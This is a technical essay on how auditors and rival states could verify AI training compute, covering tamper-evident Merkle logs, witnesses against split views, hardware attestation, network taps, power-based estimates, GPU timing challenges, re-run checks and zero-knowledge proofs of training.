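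In seven stress tests, Nitro lost at most 2.2% of the log data, while QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% because its underlying logger couldn't keep up. The lost entries were as unavailable to an investigator as if an attacker had deleted them. Nitro also runs on an ordinary Linux kernel, whereas KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 each require a modified version of one old release.

*Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, presents WinSeal, which combines tags with rapid copying to a remote server, usually within 5 milliseconds. WinSeal numbers the entries and ties each key to a number, so the auditor can still check the other entries if one goes missing. Mishra and Sekar timed three recent attacks that took 8 to 15 milliseconds to gain full control and stop the logger, so a delay of 15 milliseconds may be slightly too long.

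| System | Protection | What an intruder can still do to the newest entries | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | A tag for each entry, added in the kernel | Delete them, leaving a gap that the auditor can detect if it knows how many to expect | 8% to 11% in its designers' tests |
| QuickLog2 | One aggregate tag, updated in the kernel | Delete them, but the whole log then fails the check | 16% to 895% in Zhao and colleagues' tests |
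| HardLog | Storage on a separate device | Erase up to 15 milliseconds of less critical entries without detection | 6.3% on average |
| Nitro | One aggregate tag per processor core | Delete them, but the check then fails | About 6%, according to Mishra and Sekar |
| WinSeal | Tags and a remote copy | Delete a few milliseconds of entries, but the auditor can detect it | 15% on average |

The overheads come from different workloads, which greatly affect the results. When Mishra and Sekar tested KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 on busier machines, programs took 6 to 10 times as long on one core, and the overhead reached about 3,000% on eight cores. With the lighter workloads from the original papers, the overhead was again around 10%.

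Compute readings are a very light workload. A host with eight GPUs that recorded ten values per GPU every second would produce 80 values a second, while Mishra and Sekar's heavier tests generated hundreds of thousands of events a second. Any of these systems could keep up with the readings, and so could much slower methods based on digital signatures.

The delay between taking a reading and signing it matters less in a compute log than in a security log. A security log's most valuable entries are those made just before the intruder gained control, because they show how the attack happened. In a compute log, every minute counts equally towards the total. If an agent waits a minute before signing its readings, an intruder who breaks in once and leaves can change only that minute's readings, or 1/86,400 of a 60-day run. An intruder who stays is a greater danger, because privileged software on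 the host can change each new reading before the agent signs it, however short the delay.

Readings signed after such a takeover still have valid tags, so the auditor needs to know when the takeover happened. A security log can show this if it preserves the records of the break-in. The auditor can then accept the readings from before the takeover and look for other evidence about later ones.

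## Letting auditors verify a developer's log

Forward-secure keys protect old readings from an intruder, but a developer that controls the logging software from the start can keep the keys it should erase. An auditor can still safely let such a developer write and store its own log, but only if the auditor holds commitments to the log from early on and regularly tests the developer against them.

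*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log with three kinds of participants: clients that produce entries, a logger that nobody trusts, and auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. In a compute audit, the hosts would be the clients and the developer would be the logger. A client has to behave correctly only while it adds an entry, so the design still works if the client later helps the logger falsify earlier entries. A dishonest developer's hosts might not behave correctly even then, but an approved monitoring agent on an attested host could.

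If the developer knows that nobody will check a log head, it can alter the entries that only this head covers undetected. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat regular audits as part of what makes a log tamper-evident, and designed their log to make audits efficient.

### Proofs for a log of seven readings

An auditor who checks one reading against the head of a hash chain needs every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this takes around 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries. Their design needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the digests in a *Merkle tree*. The logger hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and continues until only one digest is left, which is the log head.

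This example uses the earlier toy hash function, which joins two three-digit numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose a host records utilisation of 41%, 39%, 44%, 40%, 38%, 42% and 37%. To keep the example short, each reading serves as its own digest.

```
                     485
                 /         \
             658             505
            /   \           /   \
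         162     172     156     037
         / \     / \     / \      |
       041 039 044 040 038 042   037
```

The seventh reading in the example has no partner, so it moves up the tree unchanged, as in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the auditor holds the head, 485, and asks for the fourth reading. The developer replies with the reading, 40%, and the digests 044, 162 and 505. The auditor then works up the tree:

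1. 044 and 040 give 172.
2. 162 and 172 give 658.
3. 658 and 505 give 485, which matches the head.

If the developer claimed that the fourth reading was 18%, the same steps would give 150, 636 and 419, so the check would fail.

A *consistency proof* shows that the developer has only added to the log since an earlier head. When the log had three readings, its head was 530, the hash of 162 and 044. To connect that head to the new one, 485, the developer supplies 044, 040, 162 and 505. The auditor hashes 162 and 044 to get 530, then combines all four digests as before to get 485. Since both calculations use 162 and 044, the first three readings must be the same in both versions.

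If the developer had changed the second reading from 39% to 18% between the two heads, the first pair would hash to 141 in the new tree, but the old head requires 162. With a sound hash function, no single set of digests could match both heads.

Crosby and Wallach's *history tree* is a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive and lets the logger rebuild any earlier head. Real implementations also hash entries and internal digests slightly differently, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.

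These proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. If 10,000 GPUs each report once a second, they produce 864 million entries a day. An inclusion proof for one day's log needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. After 60 days the log has 52 billion entries, and an inclusion proof needs 36 hashes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof.

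Writing the log is harder. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. Even in 2009, the higher rate would have been just enough for this cluster's 10,000 readings a second.

### Two histories for two readers

These proofs connect entries to a head, but they don't show that everyone has the same head. A developer could keep one log with utilisation of 18% for the regulator and another with 40% for its investors, and each would pass every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can evade their auditing methods by showing different readers inconsistent versions of the log (a *split view*). They conclude that users have to trust each log operator, and leave remedies to other specifications.

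One remedy is *gossip*, in which readers pass the heads they receive to one another. If two signed heads cover the same number of entries but differ, they prove that the developer signed two histories. If they cover different numbers of entries, the readers can demand a consistency proof. Gossip fails if the deceived readers never compare heads, which is quite possible when, for example, one is a European regulator and the other an American investor.

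*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) sets out rules for a private log whose owner sends signed heads to named outside witnesses. Each new head must come with a consistency proof. The witness also checks that the proof starts from the last head it accepted, because a developer with two logs could supply a valid proof within each. If the check fails, the witness must refuse to countersign and treat the failure as evidence of tampering. A service that only timestamps a head confirms when it existed, but doesn't rule out a second history.

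Suppose an auditor accepts a head only if at least four of five named witnesses, none of them run by the developer, have countersigned it. Two conflicting heads would need eight countersignatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Rival developers could make good witnesses because they have little reason to cover for a competitor and never see its entries.

*Non-equivocation* usually means that an operator can't show conflicting histories. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, proving that two different sequences of records can't produce the same head unless someone breaks the hash function. A developer can still keep two sequences with two heads, so an auditor offered a "non-equivocating" log should ask who the witnesses are.

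### Certificate Transparency

The largest deployment of Merkle-tree logs is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates websites use. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a site, so a certificate authority that issues a false one can help an impostor pose as that site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps. Browsers can reject certificates that lack these timestamps.

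The owner of a website knows which certificates it requested and can watch certificate logs for any it didn't request, so the logs help expose false certificates even though they don't prevent them. No outsider knows what a particular GPU was doing at a given time, so publishing its readings in a compute log wouldn't allow a similar check.

Append-only logs also recover poorly from ordinary hardware faults. In 2021, a single flipped bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 certificate log left one entry inconsistent with the head DigiCert had already signed. DigiCert couldn't correct the tree without contradicting that head, and the log stopped accepting new certificates. A developer could limit this kind of damage by starting a new log every week or keeping a separate one for each group of hosts.

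### Registering signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has generalised the idea to other kinds of records. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define how to sign a statement and register it with a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

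In a compute audit, the developer could register each log head as a signed statement, or register only a digest if the statement is too sensitive to share. The developer can also register the same statement with several services, so a split view would require all of them to collude or make the same mistake. The receipts would show when each head existed, but the services would also need to apply Mih's check to confirm that each head continues the previous one.

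The IETF published this architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026. In late November, the working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed it as the group's only finished standard, with three more documents in progress. The page also listed 39 related drafts, many about recording what AI agents do. The standard deliberately doesn't prescribe what log entries contain, so an auditor and a developer would still have to agree on a format for compute readings.

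### How an audit would run

Mih's rules and Crosby and Wallach's proofs could fit together as follows:

1. Before training, the auditor and the developer agree on a record format, a list of hosts, a schedule for heads and a set of witnesses.
2. The monitoring agent adds each reading to the log as soon as it takes it.
3. Every ten minutes, the developer sends a signed head and a consistency proof to the auditor and the witnesses.
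4. At unpredictable times, the auditor names random entries, and the developer returns each one with an inclusion proof.
5. After training, the developer discloses the total and whichever entries the auditor needs to check it.

Over 60 days, the heads and consistency proofs for a single cluster-wide log would total about 10 megabytes. A missing head would be obvious because the schedule is fixed in advance. Mih points out that readings added since the last witnessed head are no better protected than those in an ordinary log, so a developer has about ten minutes, plus any delay at the witness, to alter a reading before a witnessed head covers it.

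Kao's proofs assume that two different events never produce identical inputs to the hash function, so the record format must be unambiguous. If the agreed format left it unclear whether "18" was a percentage or a count, the developer could later choose the more convenient meaning. Kao also recommends fixed-size records, because a record's length can reveal what it describes. An IETF (2026) telemetry draft puts records into numbered segments that close at set intervals, and it requires an outside timestamp for each segment. The draft does not cover the security of the sensor values themselves.

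Random challenges test whether the developer still has the entries it committed to. If it has lost or altered 1% of them, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). The replies would total only a few hundred kilobytes. The auditor has to choose the entries after receiving the head, because otherwise the developer could prepare those entries and neglect the rest.

### Totals without the readings

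A regulator checking only whether a run passed 10^25 operations doesn't need 52 billion readings. Crosby and Wallach's tree can store a summary of the entries below each branch and include it in the hash. Their examples include a flag for important entries and the largest payment in a set of bank transactions, but any fixed calculation works, including a sum.

In the seven-reading example, the first four readings add up to 164 and the last three to 117, for a total of 281. To check the fourth reading, 40, against that total, the auditor receives the third reading, 44, and two subtotals, 80 for the first two readings and 117 for the last three. The auditor then confirms that 40 + 44 = 84, that 84 + 80 = 164 and that 164 + 117 = 281. This check shows the auditor two readings and two subtotals, but none of the other five readings individually.

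A single check can miss a false subtotal. If the developer recorded a subtotal of 40 instead of 117 for the last three readings, the total would fall to 204, and the check on the fourth reading would still pass. Only a challenge to one of the last three readings would reveal the false subtotal. To bring the running example's total from 2.07 × 10^25 to below 10^25, false subtotals would have to hide about 52% of the computing. If the readings are similar in size, each random challenge has roughly a 52% chance of testing a reading under a false subtotal, and the chance that ten challenges all miss is less than one in a thousand. The auditor must also reject negative values, because a single large negative entry could cancel half the run, and a random sample would almost never include it.

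Each log entry should record the number of operations a chip performed in an interval rather than a percentage of its peak rate, because percentages from chips with different peak rates can't be meaningfully added.

### Erasure and trade secrets

European data-protection law sometimes entitles people to have data about them deleted, but deleting an entry from an append-only log would break its proofs. Mih's solution is to keep the content in separate storage and only its digest in the log. The developer can then erase the content and leave the log intact. A staff member's username would be easy to guess from its digest, so each entry's content should also include a random string, which the developer erases along with the name. Whether the remaining digest counts as personal data is a legal question. The developer can avoid the problem more easily by using random job numbers in the log and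 keeping the list of names elsewhere.

The random strings also protect trade secrets. An inclusion proof gives the auditor the digest of a neighbouring entry, and without the random strings the auditor could use that digest to guess the entry's reading. The subtotals are harder to hide because the auditor has to see some of them, and from a series of hourly subtotals it could tell when a developer paused or restarted a run. The developer and auditor could reduce this leak by arranging the tree so that each branch mixes readings from different hosts and times.

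Witnesses learn much less, but they can still learn something from the log's size. If every GPU adds one entry a second and the log grows by 10,000 entries a second, witnesses can tell that the developer is using 10,000 GPUs. Mih suggests padding the log with reserved entries, but doesn't specify how.

After the audit, the developer may want to delete old readings to save space, which Crosby and Wallach's flags also allow. The developer and auditor could flag the entries that the developer must keep, such as those from its largest runs, and the developer could then prove that it had deleted only unflagged ones.

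### AI systems with verifiable records

An auditor could also get a total by running its own program on the log inside protected hardware, so that the readings never leave the developer's control. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues take this approach to safety tests, so that neither the developer has to reveal its model nor the auditor its test questions. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 to show that the approach is feasible.

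Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes two systems that attest to training. In Laminator (2025), a program inside an Intel protected environment hashes the training data, the settings, the model's architecture and the finished model, and the hardware signs the digests. This added at most 0.32% to training time, but the environment could run only small models. Its successor, PAL\*M (2026), uses a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU and includes the GPU's own attestation. Asokan's group tested it on language models as large as Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

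Large datasets don't fit in the virtual machine's memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator could tamper with during training. PAL\*M hashes records as the training program reads them, using a method that gives the same digest whatever order they are read in. This made training 5.7% slower, compared with 0.01% when the data fitted in memory. Checks on the dataset took 63% to 70% longer than they would without attestation, though the developer needs to run them only once per dataset. Asokan contrasts these slowdowns with zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of protected hardware to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. One such method takes about 15 minutes for each training step.

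Like EQTY Lab's signed training records, these digests could help an auditor check the model formula. If an approved program counted the tokens and parameters inside the protected environment, the auditor wouldn't need to see the data or the model.

NovaFabric, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili built to seal records of AI agents' work, combines a Merkle log with signatures and outside timestamps, and doesn't depend on hardware attestation. It detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests and recorded every expected call to a model or to a tool connected through a common protocol. However, it captured only about 65% of the evidence that the ten test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. In a test with 314 machines, it lost no records but could accept only about 62 a second. An auditor would need to know which events a logging system records before drawing any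 conclusion from an intact log.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, the system that comes closest to what a compute audit needs. CORDE runs an AI agent in a confidential virtual machine and lets the agent send a user's data outside only after a separate ledger has recorded the exact content, the recipient and the reason. The ledger also runs in confidential virtual machines, so the company that operates it can't edit the records.

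Attestation alone wouldn't prevent a split view, because the company could run two genuine ledgers, record disclosures in one and show users the other. In CORDE, each ledger creates its own key pair, and the public key identifies it. Each copy of the agent works with only one ledger and includes that ledger's key in its attestation to users. Users then check that the records they read come from the same ledger. To check that no records are missing, a user sends a nonce, which the ledger signs together with the number of that user's latest record. If that number is 50, a complete reply must contain records 1 to 50.

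Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks in which the agent used simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Recording each request took 43 milliseconds and lengthened the average task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the ledger. When the researchers made the ledger fail, the agent sent no requests.

The ledger handled about 880 records a second, which is too slow for separate readings from 10,000 GPUs every second but fast enough for 1,250 hosts that each send one batch a minute, or about 21 records a second in total. Crashes are a bigger risk than low throughput. The ledger ran on three machines, and if too many failed at once, CORDE would lose the ledger's key and the users could no longer verify their old records. Witnesses who keep their own copies of the heads would help then, even though the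 design doesn't otherwise need them.

A standard format for signed records of individual AI responses is at an earlier stage. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, Tsyrulnikov (2026) proposes a receipt that contains digests of the model, the request, the response and the host's attestation report. The proposal is an individual's informational draft and expires on 6 January 2027 unless Tsyrulnikov renews it. The receipt covers attestation of the processor but not the GPU, and it doesn't prove that the named model produced the response. It records how long the response took and how much memory it used, but has no field for the number of GPUs or operations, so an auditor couldn't add up receipts to get a compute total.

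## Measuring compute from outside the host

The logs and attestations described so far all come from inside the operator's machines, and the verifier has to trust at least one chip there. An American regulator may trust NVIDIA, Intel or AMD, but a Chinese inspector in an American data centre probably wouldn't, and an American inspector in China would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. Some researchers therefore want rivals to be able to check each other's computing without trusting the host or its chips.

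An outsider can copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, meter its electricity, time how quickly its GPUs respond to a challenge, or repeat some of the work and compare the results. Each method needs a further step to produce a compute figure.

### Taps on the network cables

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a complete system of this kind, intended for an agreement between states such as the United States and China. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

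The system relies on *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic passing along a cable. Stock exchanges already use them. Deutsche Börse, for example, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp traffic on its trading network. In a data centre, the taps would sit on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and the servers would have no other connection. A check would run as follows:

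1. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends out only the digests.
2. An optical splitter gives the operator and the verifier the same stream of digests. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest that says which work each stretch of digests came from.
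4. Later, the verifier picks digests at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers in the same building.
5. Those computers compare the traffic with the digests, repeat the declared computation and check that it gives the output the servers sent.
6. A short verdict leaves the building only if the computers agree.

The verifier holds only digests and verdicts. The digests act as commitments, so the operator can't substitute other traffic later. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a digest, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a lie or a technical fault.

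Taps on a cluster's outside links can't observe the training itself, because the data that GPUs exchange during training stays inside the cluster. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a tap for these links that is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the cluster. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the work itself.

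That could still be a serious obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the 200-billion-parameter model in the running example takes up 400 gigabytes. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold hidden channels, such as radio signals or signals on the power lines, below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the model would take about 100 years. The model's answers are much smaller, however, and the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text per second.

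To record training directly, the verifier would need taps on the links inside the cluster, where the traffic is far heavier. Cankaya expects these taps to examine only random samples of that traffic. Engineers are still working out whether optical splitters are practical at the speeds of these links.

Packets also contain fields that software fills with arbitrary numbers, which could carry hidden messages. The device that Cankaya and Kryś's team proposes overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device uses both. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months. The whole system is much further off. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction that Cankaya reviewed, many of its pieces still need extensive work.

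### Rejecting a single chain of trust

Attestation depends on a chain from a signature back to a manufacturer. Cankaya considers this unsuitable for rival states because they are unlikely to believe that a commercial vendor could resist a foreign government, let alone its own.

Inspecting the chips wouldn't establish that they can be trusted. Researchers have demonstrated a hardware backdoor that changes only the chemical doping of the silicon. It adds no circuitry, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya concludes that they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

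In the proposed system, each side instead brings a computer it trusts. The isolated environment contains at least three computers from different supply chains: one for the operator, one for the verifier and one for a third party. The computers receive the same inputs and compare their outputs, so an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way to produce a false verdict.

A computer simple enough to secure is too slow to re-run a large AI model. Each such computer therefore passes the inputs to a fast AI chip that it doesn't trust, but withholds the output that the operator claimed. A compromised chip then lacks the information it needs to return a false answer that matches the operator's claim.

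The only components that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. The most basic fibre splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

The system also depends heavily on guards and inspectors, whose work Cankaya divides as follows.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People entering and leaving, and the devices they touch; radio and sound from the servers; the taps' cabling; the outer perimeter |
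| Occasional inspection of random samples | Optical components, sensors, tamper-evident seals, and who made each device |
| No trust, even after inspection | Chips that the side relying on them didn't make; software that it neither wrote nor can formally verify |

This arrangement is plausible for a treaty, but it would be a lot to ask of a company that only has to document its training compute. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The arrangement wouldn't help with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

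### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, as with the random challenges to a developer's log.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
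|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. The checks also reduce the incentive to cheat. If they raise the chance of being caught from 2% to 95%, the expected loss from a €600 million fine rises from €12 million to €570 million.

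The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95%, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

False alarms are a harder problem. If one honest record in a thousand fails because of a hardware fault or a software bug, 300 checks of an honest operator have a 26% chance of producing at least one failure. Cankaya recommends testing the system for typical faults beforehand and agreeing on a procedure for investigating failures. Even so, an operator could plausibly blame faults for its false records if the two were about equally rare.

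### Estimating compute from power

Electricity is easier to measure than network traffic, and GPUs draw more of it when they work harder. In September 2026, a researcher published an experiment that estimated training compute from power draw on two NVIDIA V100s, a GPU model from 2017.

The researcher ran short training jobs on random tokens, using 91 combinations of model size, text length and other settings. Three of these left the GPUs idle too often to resemble serious training. The researcher ran the other 88 ten times each and calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

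The first estimates came from a formula based on energy:

training compute = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

The energy for moving data has two parts, one for traffic between each GPU and its memory and one for traffic between the GPUs. The constants come from calibration jobs. For example, suppose two GPUs use 120,000 joules above idle in 300 seconds. If moving data took 25,000 joules and overhead took 15,000 joules (50 watts for 300 seconds), 80,000 joules are left for arithmetic. At 4 joules per trillion operations, that is 2 × 10^16 FLOP.

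The researcher calibrated the formula on two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1%. Leaving out the data-movement terms reduced it to 12.9%, which suggests that a verifier may need only a power meter. A small neural network that used all the readings had the lowest median error, 10.4%. All three medians are well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows developers, though the formula was off by more than 20% for many individual configurations.

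The researcher then acted as a dishonest developer and tried to distort the estimates while using at most twice the GPU time. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate method on ordinary jobs, but its estimates were also the easiest to distort. Some tests caused the monitoring program to misidentify where one job ended and the next began. A verifier could avoid this problem by totalling energy over whole weeks.

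If a 41% underestimate carried over to the running example, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the 10^25 threshold. The same error would put a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 8.9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

However, the power readings came from nvidia-smi and the data-movement readings from DCGM, both of which run on the host. The test's rules gave the pretend developer administrator rights but prohibited interfering with the readings. A real operator could falsify them. The experiment therefore measures how well unfalsified power readings predict compute, but does not show how a verifier would obtain them.

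The verifier could put its own meter on the power cable, but that meter would also pick up the host's processors, the fans and losses in the power supply, which the nvidia-smi readings exclude, so the error would probably be larger. Modern chips also offer several number formats that use different amounts of energy per operation, while the experiment used only one. The same person designed the estimators and attacked them, so an independent attacker might do better or worse.

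### Timing and memory challenges

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that a verifier could use without trusting the host or the GPU's firmware. They send the GPU fresh tasks and time the answers, because a GPU that is busy with something else responds late. They built four probes.

| Probe | What the GPU has to do | What a late answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Search for an input whose digest is below a target, using a lot of memory | Other work is competing for the processors and memory |
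| Delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, with each step needing the previous result | Other work is using the general-purpose arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices until a digest of the result is below a target | Other work is using the tensor cores |
| Memory challenge | Hash random data that it is supposed to be holding in its own memory | The data has moved elsewhere, perhaps to make room for a model |

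The matrix puzzle is the closest to AI training, where tensor cores do most of the arithmetic. The verifier can check an answer without repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random vector *r* and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. For matrices 32,768 numbers wide, the size used in the tests, a full multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 operations and one check about 6 × 10^9. Each check catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so five checks catch it at least 31 times in 32. Because of rounding errors, the verifier has to tolerate small differences or use whole-number arithmetic.

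On a T4, a small data-centre GPU, the hash puzzle took longer when a language model was running alongside it. A model with 7 billion parameters caused a greater delay than one with 1.1 billion. The matrix puzzle showed a similar pattern on an H100.

The memory challenge gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of the H100's memory with random data and issued challenges at random moments. When the data was in the host's memory instead, the answer came more than 350 milliseconds later. A 72-billion-parameter model couldn't fit beside the data, so it pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answer.

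The first three probes, which ran continuously during ten-minute tests, raised power use noticeably and took up GPU memory. The hash puzzle and the delay function also slowed the language models. The memory challenge had a negligible effect on power and speed, but its data filled three quarters of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers would not accept that on a GPU they were using for training, but the challenge would suit GPUs they say are idle, because it leaves little room for a large model.

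Monfared and colleagues state that the probes are indicators and do not prove what a GPU computed. A late answer shows that something else was using the GPU, but not what it was or how many operations it took. The researchers did not set formal thresholds for a suspicious delay or measure how often the probes would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one.

Another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one under test. A verifier could make this harder by challenging every GPU at once, so that none is free to help. In the tests of the hash puzzle and the delay function, a controller on the host issued the tasks and timed the answers, whereas a real verifier would have to use its own clock. The memory challenge, however, worked in a test over a remote connection.

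Cankaya includes memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps, but knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### Re-running training steps

Repeating part of a training run is a much stricter test than timing a GPU, because the results have to match. One obstacle to Shavit's scheme is the computation needed to repeat a full run. Repeating only randomly sampled parts avoids this, but small mismatches in the results are harder to eliminate.

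The same sum can give different results on a GPU because computers round after each addition, so the order matters. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions can vary from one run to the next.

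One solution is to fix the order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slows training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The largest runs often split each layer of the model across several GPUs, and in that case the existing settings would reduce the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes writing special software for such runs.

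Cankaya prefers to let the operator's software run as usual and record the details that determine the rounding, such as the chip model, the software versions and how the work was divided. Another computer can then imitate the arithmetic, even if it has different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a 4-billion-parameter model generating text, but not for training.

Re-running the work on identical hardware is simpler, but the party under suspicion may have supplied that hardware. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* concedes that using the operator's own technology to catch its lies "seems fallible". It suggests isolating a copy of the operator's system from outside information and adding a less exact check on a device the verifier controls.

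Re-running a training step also requires the model's weights from just before it. At 16 million tokens per step, the running example takes about 1.08 million steps, and saving the weights at every step would fill about 430 petabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take only 430 terabytes, plus space for other training state, such as the optimiser's. The verifier could then choose random intervals and check that re-running the training from one saved copy leads to the next.

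This has a weakness if the developer supplies the only list of intervals. A developer reporting 7.8 trillion tokens instead of 17.3 trillion would have to leave out more than half of the steps. If the missing steps formed one continuous stretch, only one interval would be false, and a random sample would probably miss it. The verifier can prevent this by sampling random moments from an independent record, such as the digests from taps inside the cluster. About 33 of the 60 days would then be unexplained, and there would be a 98% chance that at least one of five random moments fell within those days.

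### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for isolated computers to re-run the work, because they keep the model and the data hidden. The developer expresses the computation as equations, commits to the intermediate values and answers random challenges that would almost certainly expose an error.

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), a review, compiles the overhead of existing systems.

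| What the proof covers | Model size | Cost of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| Text as a model generates it | 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to a model | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes on one A100 |
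| The main operations in testing a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds on one A100 |

As the figure for generating text shows, proving a model's output takes far less compute than it used to. Proving training still takes much more. Even the fine-tuning proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it covers. At that ratio, proving the whole run in the example would occupy its 10,000 GPUs for 164 years.

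The system in the last row, Liang, Guo and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026), avoids this overhead by leaving the training process out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. The work of proving doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the proof contains no information about how much compute the run used. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every backward pass of a large language model.

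Sampling makes proofs far more practical. Cankaya calculates that one GPU, at 803 seconds per proof, can produce about 108 proofs a day, so three GPUs could produce 300. However, these proofs would be about a model's output, and a training step is harder to prove.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to apply the same idea to training. Before the run, the developer commits to the model's design, its initial weights and the training data. During the run, it publishes digests of intermediate results from every layer at every step. When the auditor picks a step, the developer re-runs it on ordinary GPUs and proves that a random sample of the step's numbers is correct. If at least 1% of the step's numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing the error.

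Most earlier systems convert a model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did. The blueprint would prove the GPUs' own rounded arithmetic. It also includes a running total of FLOP. A developer could commit in advance to staying below 10^25 FLOP, and could not then produce a valid proof for any step that took the total over that limit.

The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that comes from fixing the order of additions, a cost they extrapolate from the much smaller model on eight GPUs. They think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and expect specialised verification chips to take six to ten years.

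The blueprint covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It leaves out reinforcement learning, training runs spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models.

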